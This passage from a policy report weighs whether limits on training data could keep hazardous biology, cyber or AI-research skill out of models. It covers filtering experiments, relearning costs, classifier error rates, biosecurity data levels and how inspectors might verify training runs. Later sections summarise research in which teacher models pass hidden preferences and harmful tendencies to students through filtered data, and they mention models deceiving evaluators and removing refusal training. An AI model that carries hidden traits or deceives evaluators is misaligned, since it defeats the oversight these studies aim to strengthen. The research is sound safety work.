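Limits on training data are based on the assumption that a model cannot gain a capability if the material needed to learn it is left out. Researchers test this by training pairs of models, one on a full collection of text and the other on the same collection with a subject removed. If the assumption is right, the second model should be much worse at the removed subject and about as good at everything else. It should also remain much worse at that subject when someone later tries to teach it.

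### Removing biology and medicine

*Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, reports the largest public test on ordinary text. The models had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens. Training one took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/760 of the pre-training compute in the example run from earlier sections.

To build the filters, they used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on weapons-related biology. The strict filter discarded every document containing two or more of those terms, about 8 per cent of the pre-training documents. A milder filter passed these documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Even applying the milder filter to all the data added less than 1 per cent to the computing power used for training.

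They then tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Guessing would score 25 per cent on each test.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictly filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, choosing among four answers | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Weapons-related biology, rating each answer separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% |

When the filtered model could not compare the answer options, it did no better than guessing. Its higher score on the multiple-choice version may partly reflect clues in the options, since always picking the longest one scores 46 per cent on the original question set. Filtering caused little loss of general knowledge. But the unfiltered model did not know much about the subject either, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

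In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving knowledge of biology. They used medicine as a substitute for dangerous abilities because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show any. Discarding a whole document because of one medical passage wastes harmless text, so they also tried hiding only the medical tokens.

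Hiding tokens worked much better than discarding whole documents. An unfiltered model could have matched the largest token-filtered model at predicting medical text with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when whole documents were discarded. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, and about the same in other subjects.

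Filtering was also far less effective when it began only towards the end of training, so a treaty that banned a subject halfway through a training run would achieve much less than one that banned it from the first day.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Allowing for guessing, the model lost a third of its advantage:

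(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. But it kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing, which would not satisfy a treaty meant to keep the targeted knowledge out.

### Whether filtering works on larger models

Rathi and Radford found that filtering had more effect on larger models. Two studies from 2026 found the same. One of them, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), compared models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, using data on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. As model size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others.

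Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The models ranged from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with size, because the unfiltered models improved faster. However, the effect of filtering varied greatly between virus families. In predicting the effects of mutations, the largest filtered model lost a lot of accuracy on the family that includes HIV and almost none on the family that includes influenza. An average score could therefore hide an ability that an agreement was meant to remove.

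The trend might also reverse in much larger models. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. OpenAI's GPT-2 is a mild precedent, since it learned some basic French from fragments in English documents.

Evidence from a commercial model is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological text from the data for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, and cut several biology datasets by about half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which was about as good on general tests but whose data had not been cut in the same way. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but it did not. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger gpt-oss model showed its greatest capability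 in biology.

This comparison is weaker than a matched pair because the two models may differ in other ways. It also tests a reduction in the data, not a ban. Still, if halving the biology data makes no measurable difference, a cap on a subject's data would have to be very low to have much effect, and deciding how low would take experiments that nobody has published.

Such experiments are scarce partly because they are expensive. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, as saying that most universities and non-profits cannot afford them. Large companies can, but they reveal little about their pre-training.

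### Looking up what the model never learned

A model can use a text supplied in a prompt even if that text was left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about papers on weapons-related biology, and models trained on filtered data did well when given each paper's abstract along with the question. Circuit breaking, an additional safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards worked against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

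O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could find the same text without the model, so the model might add little. That is reasonable when a single abstract answers the question. But a more capable model could read hundreds of papers, combine them and act on the result, which would help the person much more than a search engine would.

Filtering still has some value here. Rathi and Radford note that a model that has to look up a subject and reason through it step by step gives monitoring software more text to examine. This helps a company that runs the model on its own computers, but not if someone else has a copy.

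### Teaching the subject again

Anyone with a copy of a filtered model can also train it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered model on up to 305 million tokens of weapons-related biology, and it resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards. Maiwald and colleagues treat 305 million tokens, only 0.055 per cent of the 550 billion in the original training, as roughly enough to undo the filtering, and they put the computing cost below $100.

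The table compares the evidence on relearning. The studies used different subjects and measures, so the amounts are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Subject removed | Largest model tested for relearning | Later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Weapons-related biology | 6.9 billion parameters | Tested up to 305 million tokens; under $100 of computing |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Hiding tokens required 13 times as much retraining as removing the knowledge afterwards |
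| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79 |

Data may cost more than computing power when restoring a capability that filtering removed. The dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. Filtering might therefore make a model much less useful to a small group without biologists, but a government with its own weapons scientists would have little trouble assembling the data.

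Filtering training data does not prevent a model from acquiring a capability later. Restoring the capability never needs more computing power than training a new model without the filter, and in these experiments it needed only a tiny fraction of that. Relearning viral proteins took an estimated 0.25 to 0.4 per cent of the computing power used to pre-train the largest protein model.

If 0.055 per cent of the example run's 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training were enough to restore a banned subject, that training would take a thousand chips about nine hours at the speed assumed earlier. At 0.4 per cent, it would take just under three days.

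Nobody knows which fraction would apply to a model of that size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed proportionally less retraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. But relearning would take a year on those chips only if a country that wanted to break the agreement had underestimated the fraction by a factor of more than a hundred. The nuclear agreement with Iran allowed for about a year of warning. A data limit would give the other side very little warning unless inspectors also watched what developers did with finished models.

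Developers may be able to make relearning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also added training steps that made the model worse at predicting it. Their 1-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had only been filtered. If the same factor applied to the $50 that Maiwald and colleagues estimate for one retraining run on the *Deep Ignorance* model, the cost would rise to about $1,000, which would deter few criminals and no governments.

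A developer needs examples of the restricted text to train the model against it, so a complete ban on using that text would also ban this technique.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) adds the theoretical objection that a model's design and training affect how quickly it would learn harmful material later, even if a filter removed every harmful example. The paper shows that rescaling some of a model's parameters can change how fast it learns without changing its answers. Inspectors therefore couldn't conclude from a clean dataset that a model would be hard to retrain, or from slow relearning that the dataset had been clean.

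### Learning one subject from another

Even a perfect filter removes only what the model could not learn from the remaining data. Roland and colleagues show this with a very small model trained on children's stories sorted by theme. They trained one version without any stories in the category "A Deadline or Time Limit". It still predicted such stories as well as an ordinary model did 65 per cent of the way through training, presumably because they share most of their grammar and plots with other stories.

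The protein models also learned enough from other proteins to make somewhat better predictions about viral ones. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Models trained without viral data improved 36 per cent as much.

Training on computer code probably helps a model with other subjects too. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) cites research in which adding code to the training data helped make up for a shortage of other text. Many researchers also think that learning to program improves a model's reasoning in general, although none of the filtering experiments here tested this. If they are right, removing code would make a model worse at many permitted tasks, while leaving it in would keep some of the ability negotiators wanted to remove.

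Harmful and useful abilities overlap especially heavily in cybersecurity. Repairing a flaw in a program and exploiting it both require understanding why the program fails. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists cybersecurity as an unresolved case for this reason. A filter could remove manuals for attackers, but the model would still learn how software works, how it fails and how to test it.

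### Why knowledge is easier to remove than skill

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for scientific facts because they are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes most chances to learn them. They think it fails for tendencies such as writing insults or obeying harmful requests because these need no special facts. In earlier experiments with toxic text, filtered models were sometimes even easier to trick, perhaps because a model has to recognize bad behavior to avoid it.

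Breaking into a computer network depends partly on facts, such as the known weaknesses of particular programs. But an attacker also has to explore an unfamiliar system, form a guess, write code to test it and try again after a failure. These skills are also useful in ordinary programming, and they do not come from any small set of documents that a filter could find.

The experiments on filtering mostly measured how well models predicted text or answered questions. Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity, but their main tests measured how well a model predicted research papers on the subject. A model could become worse at predicting such papers without becoming much worse at attacking a network. Multiple-choice questions in biology have the same limitation, because knowing the name of a laboratory technique is very different from being able to carry it out.

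Reinforcement learning widens the difference between biology and software. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero started with the rules but no human games, and learned by playing against itself. A model can similarly practice attacking software, because a computer can check within seconds whether an attack worked, but it cannot grow a virus thousands of times a day to find out which attempts succeed.

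Further training can still raise a model's scores in biology. Wallace and colleagues saw large improvements on many biology tests after OpenAI undid gpt-oss's refusal training and gave the model more reinforcement learning. The model scored higher partly because it no longer refused and partly because it had become more capable. But these tests were done on a computer, and the model remained well short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

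Automated AI research is closer to cybersecurity than to biology in this respect, because a program can score many of the experiments, for example by measuring how well a new model predicts text. The main obstacle to practice is the computing power each training experiment needs, so a model can try far fewer research ideas than attacks on a small test network.

For these reasons, the results in biology only weakly support data limits on cyber skill, and they support limits on AI research skill even less. Filtering the data might delay both skills, but an agreement would also have to cover practice, and ordinary programming practice might restore much of the skill.

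### What filtering costs legitimate users

The general test scores understate what users would lose. A model without medical knowledge can still score well in history and physics, but it is of little use to a doctor. Scores on related subjects only show whether leaving out the data also weakened the model in those subjects.

The loss of capability extended slightly beyond the filtered subjects in some of these experiments. When Rathi and Radford filtered more aggressively, their models also became worse at the permitted subjects. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* also removed useful documents, though combining the strict and mild filters gave a slightly higher average score on general tests than no filtering. How much useful text a rule removes would depend largely on how well the classifiers work.

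Losing data may hurt developers more as they run short of text. An 8 per cent cut to the example run would remove 1.6 trillion tokens, and the developer would have to find new text or repeat other text to make up the difference. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* argues that, with enough computing power, training without a quality filter can produce the best language model. The paper concerns filters for poor writing, not dangerous subjects, but suggests that large developers may value text that smaller ones would throw away.

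Companies could reduce the cost by making two versions of a model. Rathi and Radford suggest a filtered version for the public and a complete one for trusted users. The developer could add the missing material to the filtered model at relatively low cost instead of starting again. The separate modules that Roland and colleagues tested would be cheaper still, at about a fifth of the cost of training five filtered models. Both approaches would let approved laboratories work on vaccines, but the restricted capability would then exist and could be stolen. They are therefore better suited to preventing misuse than to an agreement under which no one may build the capability.

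The fear that a government could put political material on a list of banned data also has a technical basis. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censors, notes that simple keyword filters can already remove mentions of particular historical events from training data, and that more advanced filters can remove viewpoints. Censorship can also affect developers outside the country. Western models show signs of Chinese censorship when people use them in simplified Chinese, the script of much of the text that the Chinese government controls.

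### An experiment that would test cyber skill

A better test would measure whether a model can break into a network after the ordinary programming practice that customers pay for. Researchers could pre-train two models of the same size, one with texts about attacking networks and one without, then make two versions of each. All four would train for the same length of time. One version of each model would practice only in ordinary programming environments, while the other would spend part of that time practicing attacks on simulated networks.

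| Model | Texts about attacks | Practice at attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | No |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes |

All four would try to break into new simulated networks, with and without access to a library of security papers. If A did nearly as well as D, even a data limit covering both texts and training environments would do little to restrict cyber skill. If A failed while C succeeded, practice would matter more than text, and negotiators should concentrate on environments. Data limits would look much stronger if A failed even with the library and needed much more practice to catch up.

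The researchers should also record how much computing power A needs to reach D's level, since that would show how much harder the limit makes it to acquire the skill. They should repeat the test at several sizes to find out whether the gap grows or shrinks. The same design would work for AI research if they removed machine-learning papers and research environments, and tested the models on unpublished research projects.

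*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments on pre-training data as expensive, error-prone and slow. Still, one round of this test may be affordable. Pre-training two 30-billion-parameter models on 3 trillion tokens each would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or a month on a thousand chips at the speed assumed earlier. At MIRI's estimated price for computing, this would cost a little over a million dollars, not including post-training and staff. Models of that size might be too weak for the hardest networks, but they could show whether filtering makes a difference on easier ones. Governments could pay for the experiment before negotiating data limits on cyber skill.

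## Sorting training data into permitted and restricted categories

The researchers who ran the filtering experiments decided which documents to remove, and nobody had much reason to dispute their choices. Under an international data limit, American and Chinese officials would have to agree on how to sort the data, and companies would have money at stake in the result.

A frontier training set contains too many documents for people to sort most of them by hand. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a public collection of web text, contains 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens, or about 1,000 tokens per document. At that average, the 20 trillion tokens in the example run from earlier sections would fill nearly 20 billion documents. At one document a minute, reading them would take more than 160,000 people a full working year. An inspecting body would therefore have people write the definitions,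 label examples and settle disputes, and have software sort the rest.

### Definitions and expert labels

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) presents WebOrganizer, a public tool that illustrates how training data can be sorted into categories. It sorts web pages into 24 topics and, separately, into 24 formats such as news articles and tutorials. Wettig and colleagues drafted the category definitions, had a large language model apply them to sample pages, and revised the ones that caused confusion. For example, they merged comment sections with discussion forums because models had trouble telling them apart. They also wrote rules for overlaps, such as counting nutritional science as Health but health insurance as Finance & Business.

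An inspecting body could draft its definitions the same way, but it could not merge two categories just because they are hard to tell apart. Vaccine research and weapons research overlap heavily, and the purpose of the rule is to separate them. The body would also need much narrower categories. WebOrganizer puts biology, chemistry, mathematics and engineering in a single topic, Science & Technology, which made up 4.1 per cent of the text that Wettig and colleagues sorted. Banning a topic of that size would remove 820 billion tokens from the example run.

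Specialists would then apply the definitions to several thousand documents. If American and Chinese experts labeled the same documents independently, their disagreements would show where the wording was vague. But the percentage of matching labels is a poor guide when a category is rare. Suppose each expert marks 10 of 10,000 documents as restricted, and they agree on only five of those. Their labels match on 99.9 per cent of the documents, although they would match on 99.8 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

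κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ, which measures agreement between labelers, is about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *Essential-Web v1.0* uses a variant of this measure to check that its categories have clear boundaries. A treaty could require a minimum κ before a definition takes effect.

### Training a classifier

A classifier is a model that learns from labeled documents how to label new ones. Wettig and colleagues trained theirs on labels from other models instead of people. A model with 405 billion parameters labeled 80,000 pages, and they used these to train a classifier with 140 million parameters, which they had first trained on a million labels from a smaller model. The topic classifier agreed with the large model on 93.5 per cent of test pages, and on 87.1 per cent for its worst topic.

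These figures overstate performance because they cover only the 86 per cent of pages on which the large model was at least 75 per cent confident. They leave out the borderline cases that a treaty body would worry about most. Even on the pages covered, the large model changed its answer about 2 per cent of the time when Wettig and colleagues listed the categories and examples in a different order.

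Labeling training data takes little computing power compared with training a model. A classifier with half a billion parameters labeled all of Essential-Web in about 90,000 chip-hours. Pre-training the example model takes ten thousand chips about 70 days, or 16.8 million chip-hours, so labeling a similar amount of text would add roughly half a per cent to the computing required. Each Essential-Web document has labels for subject, type of page and complexity, among other things. Inspectors could use labels like these to find, for example, every advanced document on one branch of microbiology.

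Most classifiers give each document a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a document counts as restricted. A higher threshold keeps more harmless text but also more restricted text. The amount removed also depends heavily on whether the filter has a second step. In the last stage of training for *Deep Ignorance*, the strict keyword filter removed 9.36 per cent of documents, and the milder filter, which added a classifier, removed 4.96 per cent.

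### What a 1 per cent error does at this scale

Suppose 0.1 per cent of the example run's tokens, or 20 billion, are restricted. A classifier catches 99 per cent of restricted text and wrongly flags 1 per cent of permitted text. It misses 0.2 billion restricted tokens and wrongly flags about 200 billion permitted ones. Only about 9 per cent of the flagged text is actually restricted:

restricted share of flagged text = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

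In this formula, p is the restricted share of the dataset, s is the share of restricted text the classifier catches, and f is the share of permitted text it wrongly flags. With the same classifier, the result gets worse as restricted text gets rarer.

| Restricted share of the data | Restricted tokens missed | Permitted tokens flagged | Restricted share of flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 billion | 180 billion | 92% |
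| 1% | 2 billion | 198 billion | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 billion | 200 billion | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.02 billion | 200 billion | 1% |

The 200 billion lost tokens would be only 1 per cent of the developer's data, but most would come from subjects close to virology, because a virology classifier rarely flags unrelated text such as football reports. Health pages made up 6.5 per cent of the text in the WebOrganizer study. If all the false alarms fell on a health category of that size, the developer would lose about 15 per cent of it.

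A second classifier could recheck the flagged text. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, wrongly flagged text would fall to 2 billion tokens, and 91 per cent of the text still flagged would be restricted. Missed text would double to 0.4 billion tokens. In practice, two classifiers trained on the same labels would probably make many of the same mistakes.

Even then, people could not review everything. The remaining 21.6 billion flagged tokens would make up about 22 million documents, which would take 180 people a year to read. Reviewers would have to focus on documents near the threshold and check a random sample of the others.

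The missed text is a problem for any rule that bans all restricted material from a training run. Even after filtering with this very good classifier, the example run would contain 0.2 billion restricted tokens, about two thirds of the amount that Maiwald and colleagues, in the previous section, treated as roughly enough to teach a much smaller filtered model the missing biology. Text scattered through pre-training may teach less than the same text in concentrated form, but every developer would still be in breach. A more practical rule would require developers to use an agreed classifier at an agreed threshold and remove whatever it flags, with a separate ban on deliberately adding restricted text.

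A developer who has the classifier can cheat by rewording a document until it passes, so inspectors would need a second classifier that developers never see.

### Checking the result by random sample

Inspectors could also draw documents at random and have experts read them. If a share p of the documents is restricted, the chance that a sample of n documents contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

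To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one document from a category that makes up a share p of the dataset, a random sample must contain at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) documents, which is close to 3 ÷ p when p is small. If the category makes up 0.1 per cent of documents, the sample must contain about 3,000, however large the dataset is. Reading them at one minute each would take 50 hours.

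Experts also miss some restricted documents. If they recognize only a share r of those they review, p × r replaces p in the formula.

| Restricted share of documents | Sample if experts recognize all | Sample if they recognize 80% | Sample if they recognize half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 370 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 3,700 | 6,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 37,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 370,000 | 600,000 |

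The bottom row applies to a dataset that a good classifier has already filtered, because removing 99 per cent of a category that makes up 0.1 per cent of the data leaves about 0.001 per cent. Reading 300,000 documents would take 5,000 hours, or a month for 30 people. A treaty body could staff this for each of the few largest runs.

Experts may also wrongly mark permitted documents as restricted. Suppose a sample of 3,000 documents contains three restricted ones. Experts who wrongly mark 1 per cent of the others will report about 33 documents. They would report about 30 if the dataset were clean, and chance alone would often move that number by five or six. The count by itself cannot show whether the dataset is clean, but a second group of experts can recheck 33 documents in an afternoon.

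Inspectors also need a larger sample if restricted documents are longer than average. If they are ten times as long, 0.1 per cent of the tokens is only about 0.01 per cent of the documents, and inspectors need a sample of 30,000 documents. They can avoid this by picking tokens at random and reading the documents that contain them.

Sampling is good at finding carelessness and large-scale cheating, but much worse at finding a small amount of hidden text. If a developer hid 100 million banned tokens among the example run's 20 trillion, inspectors would need to check about 600,000 random positions for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. They would also need proof that the developer trained on the dataset it showed them, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats as a separate task.

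### Security levels for biological data

Biologists have already drafted categories for data in their field. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposes sorting new pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026) brought the proposal to a wider audience in *Science*.

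| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below; the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with verified identities |
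| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known strains | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

Bloomfield and colleagues also propose a procedure for classifying data, which is as useful to negotiators as the levels. The lead scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, ideally with a simple official tool. A local or regional committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying experiments itself. Bloomfield and colleagues want deadlines and appeals because committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months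 to decide on requests for genetic data, and scientists have found it difficult or impossible to challenge their decisions.

They also want objective rules that leave little to local opinion. They criticize American policies that make scientists judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, yet their own draft uses the same phrase to define levels 1 to 4. They call the levels preliminary and would have the Board specify virus families, data types and quantities, so most of the difficult drafting remains.

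The scientific basis for the levels is incomplete too. Measurements of what a virus does belong in higher levels than its genetic sequence alone, on the assumption that a model cannot infer what the virus does from its sequence. But several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will replicate. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models can learn enough from sequences.

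Support for the scheme is also less specific than it may appear. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. But Bloomfield and colleagues say that the group endorsed data controls at a conference, and they describe the levels as their own attempt to help design those controls.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?*, a 2026 blog post by a contributor at the University of Virginia, suggests that the levels might have restricted much of the early research on the virus, such as studies of how mutations affected its ability to bind to human cells. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen that causes a significant, continuing outbreak. Under a treaty, someone would have to declare the outbreak, and requiring both Washington and Beijing to agree could delay that by weeks. It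 would be safer to let either government, or the World Health Organization, suspend the restriction for a fixed period.

The levels would need adapting for a limit on training. They control who may obtain new data but don't restrict existing data, while a training limit could also forbid developers to use material that is already public. They also rely on a scientist who knows what each dataset contains. Because no one knows web text that well, inspectors would still need a classifier for the papers, textbooks and forum posts that discuss the same research. The levels would be most useful for specialized datasets that a company deliberately adds to its training data.

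An appeals panel should hear cases about definitions, thresholds and whole collections. No company would contest the loss of one web page, but it might contest a definition that removed a whole medical journal. If the panel's American and Chinese members disagreed, the material could stay out of training until they settled the matter, since a developer can usually add text to a later run but cannot easily remove it from a finished model.

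### Documents and environments that are hard to sort

WebOrganizer assigns each web page only its most prominent topic. A long medical textbook with two pages of restricted methods would be labeled Health, and those two pages would pass inspection. The classifier reads at most 8,192 tokens at a time, so inspectors would have to split longer documents or risk missing the text past that limit.

Inspectors could instead label individual tokens, as Rathi and Radford did in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. But Rathi and Radford note that their classifier finds tokens related to a subject, whereas an ideal filter would find the tokens that improve a dangerous ability. The history of a disease can contain a great deal of virology that wouldn't help anyone make a virus, and a general passage on laboratory technique might help even if it never mentions viruses. Short passages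 that each look harmless can also add up to a complete method.

The classifier needs separate tests for each language. WebOrganizer's classifier started from a model for English text, so there is no reason to expect it to be as accurate in Chinese. Inspectors could translate several thousand labeled documents and measure how often the classifier's label changed. If it missed more restricted text in Chinese, the limit would be weaker for developers who used more Chinese data, and the American side would probably object. Separate thresholds could give both languages the same miss rate, but one of them would have more false alarms.

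Training environments are far fewer than web pages, so people could examine many of them individually. They could sort them by what earns points, as suggested earlier, but an environment's purpose is not always clear from its scoring program. For example, awarding points for repairing a faulty server program looks like ordinary software work. If the model must first break into the server to show that the fault is real, it also gets practice at attacking.

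When reviewers can't agree on how to classify a training environment, they could test its effect directly. They would train a small model in the environment, measure its restricted skills before and after, and compare the gain with that of an identical model trained for the same time on ordinary tasks. A large extra gain would put the environment in the restricted category regardless of its label. A small extra gain would be less conclusive, because a more capable model might learn something from the environment that the small one could not.

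### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Synthetic data is the hardest case because its content may not reveal everything a model learns from it. The main evidence comes from *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. According to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write number sequences. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy then chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teacher models with broadly harmful tendencies also passed those on through numbers.

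Gisler and colleagues found a similar effect in ordinary prose. They had a teacher model paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals, and they discarded every paraphrase that changed the meaning. When the teacher preferred dolphins, training on the remaining paraphrases still made a student model 19 points more likely to prefer dolphins. The effect was nearly as large when the sentences contained insults to dolphins. However, it was strong for only two of the five animals and was not statistically significant for owls.

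Other work suggests that the effect is fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The effect disappeared when the researchers adjusted all of the model's parameters, as developers do in pre-training, and usually disappeared when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed from those used in training. This is reassuring about the open models tested, but many of the strongest results come from OpenAI models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

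Inspectors do not yet have a dependable way to find the data responsible for a model's behavior. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested methods that estimate how much each piece of training data contributed to a behavior. In one model, the best method worked well for a preference for dogs but less well for a preference for elephants, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Inspectors would also have to know which behavior to look for.

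Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, tried to remove that requirement. They had one teacher model write datasets for several unrelated tasks and trained a separate copy of the same base model on each. Each copy learned different skills, but the teacher's hidden trait changed the parameters in much the same way every time, so the change the copies shared pointed to the trait. Exaggerating that change made the model bring up the teacher's favorite animal in unrelated conversations. However, the method always finds some shared change, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result.

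Hidden transfer is less of a concern for a limit on subjects such as virology. In the experiments, student models picked up preferences and tendencies, but none was shown to learn a body of technical knowledge from unrelated text. Sorting by content therefore remains reasonable for knowledge. If an agreement also aimed to keep out tendencies such as deceiving evaluators, developers would have to record which model wrote each piece of synthetic data, and inspectors would have to test that model. Gisler and colleagues suggest the same two precautions. The riskiest teacher models would be those that share a base model with the student, because the evidence for hidden transfer is strongest in that case.

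### Existing duties to open training data

No current law requires this kind of sorting, but the European Union and China both make developers disclose some information about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires companies that put a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content. The European Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets and the most heavily used websites, but not individual documents. Anyone can read the summary, including a rival government. But a large scientific website may hold both permitted and restricted papers, and the summary would not show which of them the developer used.

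China's government can inspect training data in more depth, but outsiders learn less from its inspections. Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express that these powers come from the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which also regulate how companies handle and label pre-training data. The results go to the Chinese government, and Zhao mentions no access for foreign inspectors.

Both duties depend on what a company does with its model. The European summary is due when a model reaches the market, and the Chinese rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public. Zhao adds that releasing a model for download may not clearly count as a service in China. A company that kept a model to itself and used it only for AI research could fall outside both sets of rules, although an agreement on automated AI research would be aimed at such models. An international limit would have to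 apply from the start of training. It would also have to give the other country's inspectors labels for the whole dataset and access to a random sample of the documents.

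## Checking declared runs and finding undeclared ones

Inspectors who have sampled a dataset and found it clean still don't know whether the developer trained on it, or whether someone is training another model at an undisclosed site. Researchers have made good progress on checking declared training runs, which countries report to the inspecting body. Undeclared runs are harder to rule out because inspectors have nothing to check until someone finds the chips.

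### Committing to the data

Shavit (2023) proposed the basic method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Developers would keep records of every large training run, including the data, the code and copies of the model saved along the way, so that inspectors could later repeat parts of it. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) adapted earlier work on proving who had trained a disputed model into a procedure, which they tested on small language models.

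Before training, the developer runs the dataset through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string. The developer gives the string to the inspectors as a data commitment. It reveals none of the text, but the developer can't change the dataset later without the inspectors noticing.

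Inspectors would need every document to check a single hash of the whole dataset. The developer can instead hash each document, then keep hashing the results in pairs until only one hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the developer prove that a document belongs to the dataset by supplying it along with a few other hashes. For the nearly 20 billion documents in the example run from earlier sections, about 35 hashes would be enough.

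Choi and colleagues also use the dataset's hash to generate the random numbers that set the model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Otherwise a developer could start with a model that had already learned banned material and claim that its parameters were random. If the developer altered one document afterwards, the hash would produce different initial parameters and a different data order, and the saved copies of the model would no longer match them.

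### Repeating a random part of the run

A commitment shows which dataset the developer promised to use. To check whether the developer kept the promise, inspectors can repeat randomly chosen parts of the training (a partial re-run).

Suppose the developer of the example model saves 10,000 copies of it at equal intervals during pre-training. Each segment between copies covers 2 billion tokens and takes the ten thousand chips ten minutes. The developer commits to the copies by hashing them, and the inspectors choose segments only after that. For each segment, they load the copy from its start, train it on the committed data with the developer's code, and compare the result with the next saved copy. If the developer added other text, the two should differ.

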